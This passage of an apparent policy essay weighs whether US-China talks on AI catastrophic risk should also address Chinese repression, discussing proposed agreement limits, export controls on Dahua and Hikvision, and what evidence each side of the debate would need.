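- Neither government may use information from the agreement for ordinary policing, or has to supply the other with monitoring software.
- Both remain free to impose sanctions and export controls over human rights.

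The last rule protects the measures that Fergus Ryan of ASPI recommends in CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*. Ryan wants democracies to block exports that help repression and to more strictly enforce existing sanctions on the Chinese camera companies Dahua and Hikvision.

These rules fit Beijing's doctrine better than other ways of addressing repression, because they limit the agreement instead of judging how China governs. Beijing would probably resist the last one, since it wants fewer export controls. The ban on police use would also be very hard to verify inside China, so the safest course is to withhold personal data and monitoring software.

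Even a carefully worded agreement could improve Beijing's image. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* argues that Xi's AI diplomacy aims to present China as a responsible leader while spreading rules that ignore human rights. A narrow agreement on weapons and models that escape human control would help that effort less than a broad declaration praising "people-centered" AI, which other governments do not need to sign.

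### What each side would have to show

People who want the talks to cover repression need evidence that AI is replacing people who might refuse orders, such as police drones that can use force without an officer's approval. They also need an example of pressure in a security negotiation with China winning a concession that pressure elsewhere had not. If Beijing released several of the named prisoners to save an AI agreement, Kadeer's argument would look much stronger.

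Those who want to keep repression out of talks on catastrophic risk must show that a narrow agreement would constrain Beijing, and that governments would still press it on human rights. Outsiders can check the second point fairly easily by watching whether Washington keeps its Xinjiang sanctions in force while the AI talks continue, and whether American officials still ask about Gulshan Abbas.
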